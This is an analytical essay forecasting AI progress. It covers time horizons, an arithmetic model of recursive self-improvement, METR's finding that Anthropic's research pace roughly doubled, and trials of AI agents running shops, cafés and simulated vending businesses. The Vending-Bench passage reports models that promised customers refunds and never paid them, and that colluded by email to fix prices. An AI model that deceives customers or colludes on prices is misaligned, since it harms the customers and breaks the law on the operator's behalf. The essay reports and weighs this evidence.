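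METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer. Time horizons in other fields also grew exponentially, but from very different levels. METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the four-month rate. If AI's time horizon in a field is a hundredth of its horizon in software and grows equally fast, that field would be a little over two years behind.

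The assumption that AI progresses equally fast across fields is hardest to justify where feedback is slow, as with factory investments and war plans, because developers have far fewer clear successes to reward in training. Results on WeirdML suggest that progress may not accelerate even in programming when conditions differ from those developers train for.

Work with unclear requirements was still very hard for AI in mid-2026. The benchmark AA-Briefcase imitates office projects that take several weeks and whose information is scattered across thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details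 that required combining several sources, and a busy manager could easily overlook those errors.

A single score for meeting every requirement can hide partial progress. In July 2026 METR instead compared how much improvement people and AI agents could achieve for the same money. The task was to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had been improving for two years. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, people spent roughly $2,500 on each further 1% gain in speed. The six AI models were better value than people only on small budgets, with estimated break-even points between zero and $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. Newer models have since overtaken all six.

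Kwa and colleagues point out that AI abilities in different fields have tended to rise together, so a system that could do a month of software work might be broadly capable. But that correlation comes largely from tests with known answers. It is even less reliable as a guide to how AI would perform against opponents, because a rival company or an enemy army can study an AI system's habits and change tactics to exploit them.

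## AI doing research and invention

AI systems that develop their own successors could set off runaway progress, which forecasters call an intelligence explosion. That can happen only if AI gets better at research faster than further improvements get harder to find.

### A simple model of the loop

Let R stand for all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far, and A for the quality of the software. Suppose that quality is a power of cumulative effort:

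A = R^r

The exponent r measures how much software improves as research effort accumulates. Doubling cumulative effort makes the software 1.7 times as good if r is 0.8, and 2.3 times as good if r is 1.2. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so new effort is added at a rate proportional to A.

To double A, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which is 2.38 when r is 0.8 and 1.78 when r is 1.2. Each doubling of A therefore takes that many times as much new effort as the one before. But the effort arrives twice as fast, because the software doing the research is twice as good. The time each doubling takes, relative to the one before, is:

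r = 0.8: 2.38 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.19

r = 1.2: 1.78 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.89

So each doubling takes 19% longer than the last when r is 0.8, and 11% less time when r is 1.2. At exactly 1, the time stays the same. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go as follows:

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 8 months |
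| Tenth doubling | 57 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| All ten | 25 years | 10 years | 6 years |

When r exceeds 1, the waits between doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time, about nine years when r is 1.2. In reality, r would eventually fall because software can't improve forever, but progress could become extremely fast before then.

The further r is above 1, the faster software progress accelerates. If r is 1.2, software has to become 64 times as good before its doubling time halves, whereas if r is 2, it only has to become four times as good.

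The loop makes a large difference even when r is above 1. With r at 1.2, each doubling would take 78% longer than the last if a fixed number of people did all the research. Developers have avoided that slowdown by adding researchers and computing power every year.

### Scarce computing power and human steps

The simple model ignores the computing power that experiments need. Someone with an idea for a better training method has to train a model to test it, and a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Suppose that research effort depends equally on labor and computing power:

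effort = √(labor × computing power)

If the number of chips stays fixed, software that is twice as good produces research effort only 1.41 times as fast. With r at 1.2, each doubling then takes 1.78 ÷ 1.41, or about 1.26, times as long as the last. Progress therefore slows, and would accelerate only if r exceeded 2. In practice, the chip constraint may slow progress less than this, because developers keep buying chips and a better researcher wastes fewer experiments.

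Steps that only people can do slow the loop as well. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a job speeds up when only part of it gets faster, and his result is known as Amdahl's law. If AI does a fraction p of the work s times as fast:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a project takes people ten weeks, and AI can do nine weeks of that work. People spend the other week choosing the question and judging the results. If AI works ten times as fast as people, the project takes 1.9 weeks, a speedup of about 5.3 times. If AI works instantly, the project still takes a week, so automating 90% of the work can speed it up at most tenfold.

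Automating 99% of research work raises the cap on its speedup to a hundredfold. The last few human steps could hold progress back for a long time, then let it accelerate sharply once AI takes them over. This is one reason forecasters care so much about the superhuman AI researcher, which would leave few such steps.

The same logic makes it hard to interpret counts of AI-written code. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, first author of METR's time-horizon paper, tried to estimate how much more a researcher achieves as a result, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the output of code. An eightfold rise would then mean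 that AI had sped up the other work too, or that people were producing code they would once not have bothered to write.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best outside evidence that the loop has begun is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 key staff. They also saw data that included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents, according to a METR list quoted by Mowshowitz. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the researchers did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or the unreleased models.

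METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI to estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. After considering all the evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

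METR had reasons not to expect AI development to accelerate, since research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the opening of METR's report. A marked acceleration would therefore probably require some other input to grow greatly. METR thinks that input is AI labor, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to it.

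METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in scores. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but could not account for how long it has lasted. The timing also fits recursive self-improvement (RSI), because scores began to rise faster around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

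However, the timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR believes causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The case for AI as the main cause therefore depends on what happened in 2026, and outsiders can see less of that evidence.

Claude worked mainly as an assistant. Staff told METR that research had sped up because people were using AI, although there were early signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. One researcher said the company was finding promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Trying many ideas can speed up research even if Claude can't identify the good ones, provided there is enough computing power to test them.

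METR's report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

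Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of AI progress in one. In August, the company reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, according to 80,000 Hours. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". 80,000 Hours adds that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market launch that it has crossed the threshold, partly because of what it expects from its next models.

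### Has progress really doubled?

The estimate depends on the models and methods used. Anthropic had published lower figures with two earlier models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its figure is higher than the more recent of those because it includes newer, unreleased models.

| Source of the estimate | Pace relative to the past | Basis |
|---|---|---|
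| METR, overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | All the evidence, including the redacted part |
| METR, main analysis of test scores | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
| METR, other analyses of test scores | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different statistical choices |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 | Includes other companies' models |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Leaves out the newest unreleased models |
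| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | The company's estimate about six weeks before METR's report |
| Toby Ord | 1.4 | Treats part of the gain as a one-off jump |

Ord objects that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-time gain. A jump in the middle of a series makes the trend look steeper. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic left unredacted, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. He may well be right, but readers would have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

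The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic was catching up, which is easier than leading because a follower can copy others' methods. In that case, its acceleration should fade now that it is among the leaders. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic had tuned its models to the tests less closely than its rivals had. Tadepalli examined public data expecting to undermine METR's result, but 80,000 Hours reports that he ended up convinced.

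According to Naam, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This may be compatible with METR's finding, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute. A company that spends heavily on running AI agents is both increasing its inputs and automating research. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

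Even if the pace has doubled, r could still be below 1. If AI began to contribute as much research effort as the entire human staff, total effort would double, and the pace of progress would initially double too, whatever the value of r. With r at 0.8, progress would then slow again unless people and computing power kept increasing. To tell runaway acceleration from a one-time gain, researchers would need to see the pace keep rising for reasons other than extra people, chips or newly automated tasks. METR did find evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, and it saw no strong diminishing returns.

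### How much work AI does inside the companies

Anthropic's employees believe AI helps them far more than METR's estimate suggests. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was twice what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

The two figures can both be right. Suppose staff really do work 12 times as fast, but their work accounts for only 55% of the time it takes to develop a new model, with experiments and training runs taking up the rest. Amdahl's law gives:

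1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12) ≈ 2

But there are good reasons to distrust the polls. METR regards them as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not give a whole company the same gain. People may also count work they would have skipped without AI. Someone who uses Claude to test ten ideas, when she would otherwise have tested only the best two, has not necessarily made five times as much progress.

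Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of a fourfold productivity gain. Anthropic would have to be as happy with technical staff who did everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings, writing and thinking, as it is with its current staff and AI assistance. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the fourfold gain Anthropic had reported for an earlier model met this standard.

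People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%, as Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* recounts. The tools were far weaker than those of 2026, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but the programmers' misjudgment is still relevant. In May 2026, METR (2026) cited its earlier research on surveys of such estimates when it criticized Anthropic for relying on one to argue that the risk from automated research was low. METR also objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

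By Anthropic's measure, Claude did almost none of the company's research from start to finish early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, still under human supervision. Todd extrapolated the company's data, as Mowshowitz notes, and found that Claude would lead most research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones, but companies usually automate the easiest work first. By Amdahl's law, the tasks not yet automated limit how much the research as a whole can speed up.

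Evidence from other companies is mixed. According to therandomarchivist in *2027*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", but his remark doesn't quantify the effect. OpenAI's more detailed data showed only a small speedup.

Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures upward, because researchers may have given the agents vague or unsolvable tasks and some of the agents' tools failed. Even after this adjustment, he finds that the real tasks AI can complete 80% of the time are less than a hundredth as long as the original *AI 2027* scenario projected. He acknowledges that seven doublings would close such a gap, which would take a little over two years if each took four months. At OpenAI, however, the 80% time horizon has grown far more slowly than the 50% one, which suggests that its agents increasingly help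 with long tasks but still need close checking.

### From METR's report to a forecast for 2027

To turn METR's findings into a forecast, Lifland and colleagues first estimated how much faster progress was because of AI. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in the figure based on test scores gives:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

They stress that speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is much more impressive than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If labor and computing power matter equally, as in the square-root formula above, employees would have to become about 2.9 times as productive to produce that speedup. The group estimates that AI's contribution had reached this level five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

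The group then extrapolated several trends to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste (the skill of choosing which experiments to run) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research Claude does | Late 2027 |
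| Extend the growth in how much each extra ECI point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's main model that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

The first method assumes that progress continues at its recent pace and still gives 2027, so the forecast does not depend entirely on progress speeding up. Davidson's model, which does depend on acceleration, predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software can sustain the feedback loop without more chips. In the simple model, this means that r exceeds 1.

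The last method uses the AI Futures Model, which the group ran many times with different values for unknown quantities. The group kept only the runs in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. In a typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. That is a strong assumption about systems that, according to METR, worked mainly as assistants.

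The group also tried requiring AI's speedup to be 1.2 in May. This moved the predicted date later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than in most runs that reached 1.7 by November. Two uncertain measurements half a year apart can therefore noticeably change the forecast.

Filtering the runs also treats METR's estimate as correct, although even the group's most aggressive August forecast had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance. A result that surprising could mean that AI research is accelerating much faster than expected, or that the measurement is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would report such a speedup 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Starting from a 4% chance, the probability that the speedup is real becomes:

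(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

Relying entirely on the August model, as this calculation does, would also be a mistake. The model left out much that Anthropic's staff already knew, and the group has looked for errors in the model's structure. But the result is a reason for forecasters to give some weight to both explanations.

Much of the surprise disappears if Ord is right. A total acceleration of 1.4, with 80% of it due to AI, would mean AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so 1.3 would have been at the top of his range. After reading METR's report, Greenblatt called his earlier forecast seriously wrong and treated the report as strong evidence for superintelligence within one to two years.

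Most of the simple extrapolations use Anthropic's data, and several rely on staff self-reports or on a version of the ECI. An error in those sources would shift several dates at once, so the similarity of the dates is weaker confirmation than it seems. The group warns that the self-reports may be too optimistic, but it also notes that most of its simple methods leave out any further speedup from automation.

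Lifland and colleagues put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in the second half of 2027, AI would have at most six months to progress from the best AI research to virtually every kind of cognitive work. Steady progress is unlikely to be enough, so this forecast depends much more heavily on the loop of AI speeding up AI research, and on research skill carrying over to other fields. Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives on schedule, a shortage of chips, or of data from hospitals and factories, could delay further progress for years.

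Other people who took METR's report seriously gave somewhat lower odds. Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year. thezvi worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility, and points out that small changes in acceleration can greatly change the date.

For all its dates, the group also assumes there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic has a commercial reason not to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's stock market filing as making recursive self-improvement its core business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to rivals if it fails.

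### Invention outside AI

AI research is unusually easy for AI to speed up because it consists largely of writing code and running experiments on computers. Other fields differ in how long it takes to test whether an idea works.

AI has advanced quickly in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. Besides Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 80,000 Hours mentions a problem that had been open for 87 years before AI helped to settle it. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, even as AI helps to solve such famous problems, so the scores may understate how much AI can now do.

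Another explanation is that in mathematics, a rare success can outweigh many failures. A failed proof uses little more than computing time, while a single correct one can be a historic result. If an AI system has only a 1% chance of solving any given open problem, and the chances are independent, it has a 95% chance of solving at least one of 300. The same system would do very badly on a test that counts every failure. Famous proofs are therefore good evidence that AI can make major discoveries, but weaker evidence that it can do a mathematician's daily work reliably.

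Someone still has to check AI's results. Suppose it takes two years to find a proof and one year to check it. Even if AI found the proof instantly, mathematicians would get a confirmed result only three times as fast. Writing proofs in a language that a computer can verify would remove much of this delay, although people would still have to make sure the computer had checked the right statement.

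Finding security flaws in software is similar, because a computer can often show that a flaw is real by exploiting it. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to 80,000 Hours.

Progress is harder to speed up where experiments depend on living things or machinery. A patient's body takes just as long to respond to a treatment no matter how intelligent its inventor is. If a drug takes ten years to develop, with three spent designing the molecule and seven testing it on animals and people, an AI that designed the molecule instantly would make the whole process only 1.4 times as fast (10 ÷ 7).

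AI could still greatly increase the number of new drugs. If one in ten drugs that enter trials now succeeds, and AI raises that to one in five by choosing better candidates, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs. Companies could also test more candidates in parallel if they had enough money, laboratories and volunteers. Simulations could replace some experiments, but researchers would first need to check their accuracy against experimental data.

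AI might therefore surpass the best drug designers years before patients benefit. In the example above, if a superhuman system designed a molecule at the end of 2027, the trials would not finish until the end of 2034.

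## Economic management

Economic management ranges from running a corner shop to directing a large firm or setting a country's interest rates. A shopkeeper learns within days whether a price is too high, but a finance minister never finds out what a different budget would have done. There is therefore less evidence about how well AI can do the larger jobs.

### Running a small shop

An AI would outdo a human shopkeeper if it earned more from the same premises, budget and customers, after covering its own running costs. Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic on a shop that began as a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025).

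A version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the staff chat system. People restocked the fridge, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler. Anthropic reported that Claudius was good at finding suppliers but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Scottish soft drink, which sold for $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount even though they were nearly all of its customers. After someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days.

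Later that year the experimenters switched Claudius to newer models and gave it a customer database, a record of what each item had cost and a browser for checking prices. They also made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which Anthropic counts among the most useful changes. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

A second AI agent, which acted as chief executive, helped much less. It set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. With $2,649.20 earned toward a target of $15,000, it told Claudius that $12,287.25 remained, instead of $12,350.80. Both agents were also willing to agree on a price for January onions in advance, until an employee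 told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

Many of the customers were trying to trick the agents, which made the job harder than running an ordinary office shop. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* also tried to trick a machine in their newsroom. According to Futurism, it started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. But people also lie to the staff of real shops, and more would try to deceive an agent that controls a bank account.

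### The simulated vending machine

Andon Labs also built a simulation to test many models under similar conditions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent haggles with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and deals with failed deliveries and demands for refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

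| Model or strategy | Money after one year | When reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | Early 2026 |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 | Early 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Early 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5, competing with two other models | $11,182 | August 2026 |
| Strong human strategy, as estimated by Andon Labs | About $63,000 | |

The first three scores come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, and the fourth from Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 earned about 18% of the human estimate, but its rivals may have taken some of its customers, so its score is not strictly comparable with the others.

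The human figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn rather than a person's actual earnings. In the original, simpler version of the test, the only human volunteer finished with $844, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200. Current models may therefore beat a beginner by a wide margin and still fall far short of a skilled trader.

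Part of the profit came from conduct that a real business could not get away with for long. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and never paid it. In the August test, the models emailed one another to coordinate prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Their instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize their bank balance, so these results are weak evidence of how they would behave under ordinary instructions. Still, a score based only on the final bank balance leaves out the fines and prison sentences that real price-fixing can lead to.

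### The accounts of a real shop

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a boutique in San Francisco, Andon Market, and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run it. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna designed the logo, chose the stock and hired two people, but the founders signed the lease and helped with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna also failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find a worker at the last minute.

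After five months, just over $60,000 was left. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts revenue at around $20,000 and the fees for the AI at about the same. If the budget started at $100,000, took in $20,000 and ended at $60,000, the shop spent:

$100,000 + $20,000 − $60,000 = $60,000

That is too little to cover everything. Five months' rent alone comes to $37,500, and rent plus AI fees comes to $57,500, which leaves almost nothing for stock, furniture and wages. Andon Labs employs the staff and pays them itself, so the shop's budget probably leaves out their wages, and perhaps the AI fees too. A fuller account, assuming two full-time workers at $20 an hour for 22 weeks, looks like this:

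| Item | Five months |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $20,000 |
| Rent | −$37,500 |
| AI fees | −$20,000 |
| Wages (assumed) | −$35,000 |
| Result before buying any stock | −$72,500 |

If goods cost the shop half their sale price, it would have to sell $23,000 worth a month to cover rent and AI. It sold about $4,000 worth. Luna was partly to blame, since it charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. But a human manager might also have failed to attract enough customers to an expensive shop selling candles and art prints, and the founders never expected it to make much money. Without a similar shop run by a human for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the loss the AI caused.

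Luna's record as a boss is just as mixed. In August it recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had by then forgotten its own attendance policy and needed a reminder. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) notes that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna could spend money on its own, but it needed human approval to fire someone. The company promises that, "for now", nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone (Fortune, 2026).

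Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, has had similar trouble. The café made more than $5,700 in sales in its first weeks, but less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Much of the budget had gone on one-time setup costs. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The baristas explained that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) retells the story from Andon Labs' own account in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

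By November Mona was running on a newer OpenAI model, but the café's display case was empty. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona had stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food in the summer because some of it went to waste. Customers who came in for lunch left again. Suppose a bun costs the café 10 kronor and sells for 35. Stocking one more bun is profitable on average if its chance of selling is above 10 ÷ 35, or about 29%. A café that follows this rule throws something away on most days. Mona cut waste to nearly zero but lost the food sales and the coffee sales that would have come with them. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café now makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days its AI fees match or exceed its revenue.

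### Directing a large firm

A chief executive of a large company chooses which products to develop, which managers to trust and where to invest. An AI would outdo human executives if the companies it ran got better results than similar firms over many years, with enough companies to rule out luck. No such test exists, so the evidence covers only parts of the job.

Economic management includes professional desk work, which OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, tests across 44 occupations, including financial managers. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a sales forecast. Other professionals compared the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 48% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

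The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architectural plans, animated videos and games. An agent succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept the finished work. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That score predates all models released in 2026, so current agents may do much better.

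GDPval gives the AI a clear request and all the files it needs, and an AI that narrowly won every task would get a perfect score. In the Remote Labor Index, one unreadable file can make a project fail even if the rest of a week's work is good. An executive's work is more like the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and executives also have to decide which tasks are worth doing.

Forecasting is a more promising part of the job. Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan and two colleagues asked AI models, 346 managers and three investors to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on a crowdfunding site. The projects began after the models' training data ended, so that data could not include the results. The models compared every pair of projects twice, making 870 comparisons. The best human forecasters picked the winner in three out of five comparisons and Gemini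 2.5 Pro in nearly four out of five, according to *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026).

Gemini's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With only 30 projects, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.87, and picking the best of several models slightly inflates its score. The three investors are too few to represent their profession. Even so, Gemini's lead over several hundred managers is large, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model.

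Adding human judgment to the AI's predictions made them worse. Averaging forecasts usually improves accuracy when the forecasters make different mistakes of similar size, but here the people's mistakes were larger. If this holds for other business decisions, a firm that keeps a human in charge of the final forecast would forecast less accurately. The study covered one narrow setting, so Csaszar does not claim that AI has overtaken strategists in general.

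AI has also done well at forecasting world events. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a contest on questions that mostly resolve within months, a system from the startup Mantic finished eighth against human forecasters. An AI has since won one of these cups.

Executives need to make harder forecasts than the managers in the Michigan study, who only had to predict what would happen to other people's projects. A firm considering a 10% price cut has to think of that option, then predict what will happen if it cuts the price and what will happen if it doesn't, and it will only ever observe one of the two. Crowdfunding totals also only show which projects people backed in the first weeks, and a project can raise a lot of money and still never deliver a product.

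### Directors and forecasts

An AI could not legally join many boards, even if it outperformed every executive. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be human. Germany has the same rule for the management boards of stock corporations. Britain requires at least one human director and allows the others to be companies, but not software, because software has no legal personality.

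These laws restrict who holds the office more than who makes the decisions. A human director could approve whatever an AI proposed, although a British director who never exercised independent judgment might be breaching a legal duty. Some American business forms have looser rules than corporations, and the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that software could in effect control a limited liability company with no human members. Few courts have had reason to consider the idea.

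Companies have already given AI executive titles without the authority that normally comes with them. In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon named a program called Tang Yu rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. The appointment shows that a firm can find such a title useful for publicity, but it does not show that the program chose the firm's investments.

Few people have predicted when AI will run companies. In a 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Altman said it would be shameful if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive, and he expected AI to be able to run most of a large department in less than ten years. Amodei said in May 2025, with 70–80% confidence, that the first billion-dollar company with one human employee would appear in 2026, though that employee would presumably still be in charge. Andon Labs' co-founder Axel Backlund told Observer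 he was "quite sure" that AI will be capable of being a manager, but gave no date. None of the large expert surveys includes a question about when an AI will run a major firm.

### Steering an economy

To manage an economy better than officials do, an AI would have to come closer to goals that a government or parliament has set, such as 2% inflation. Most tests use simulations, because researchers can't replay a real economy's history under different policies.

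Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer trained an AI to set American interest rates in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (2021), a paper for Germany's central bank. They fitted a model of the economy to data from 1987 to 2007, then had the AI try different rules on it, with more reward the closer inflation and output came to their targets. In their neural-network model of the economy, the best rules scored over 43% lower than the Federal Reserve's actual rates on a standard measure of how far inflation and output were from those targets.

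The comparison favors the AI. It assumes that the economy would have reacted to the new rule as it did to the old one, but the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that it would not. Banks and households form expectations about what a central bank will do. If a new rule raises rates sooner, people will borrow and bargain over wages differently, and the relationships seen in the old data will change. The researchers also trained the AI on a model built from the same years on which they tested it, while the Federal Reserve had to act without knowing what came next.

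In Salesforce's AI Economist project, AI workers in a simulation gathered materials, traded and built houses, adapting their behavior as another AI set their income taxes. Its taxes scored 16% higher on a combined measure of equality and productivity than those set by a well-known formula from economic theory. But some workers learned to lower their tax bills by alternating between high and low incomes. The tax-setting AI could learn to respond because it could run the simulation millions of times, which a finance ministry cannot do with a real economy.

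Trials closer to central banks' daily work are more modest. In 2025, Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai tested a general-purpose AI agent for the Bank for International Settlements. In simulations, the agent decided which payments to send and how much cash to hold back. Without special training, it kept a cautious reserve and put urgent payments first, as a sensible cash manager would. Such decisions are much easier to check than decisions about interest rates.

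Albania has, at least nominally, gone furthest in giving AI a role in economic management. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI assistant that already helped citizens obtain documents online, as his minister for public procurement. He promised that it would gradually take over decisions on government contracts and make them free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for the virtual minister and its decisions.

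AI is better suited to procurement than to setting interest rates, because governments award many contracts and auditors can compare prices and bids. To test an AI, a government could randomly assign some tenders to it and others to officials, then compare the cost and quality of the purchases. An AI that evaluates bids fairly can still produce a corrupt result if an official writes the requirements so that only one firm can meet them.

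### Could a computer replace the market?

Economists argued about machines running whole economies long before anyone could test the idea. Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case against it in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns particular times and places, such as an idle machine in one workshop or a ship sailing half empty. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to gather it in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers worldwide use less of it even if they don't know why.

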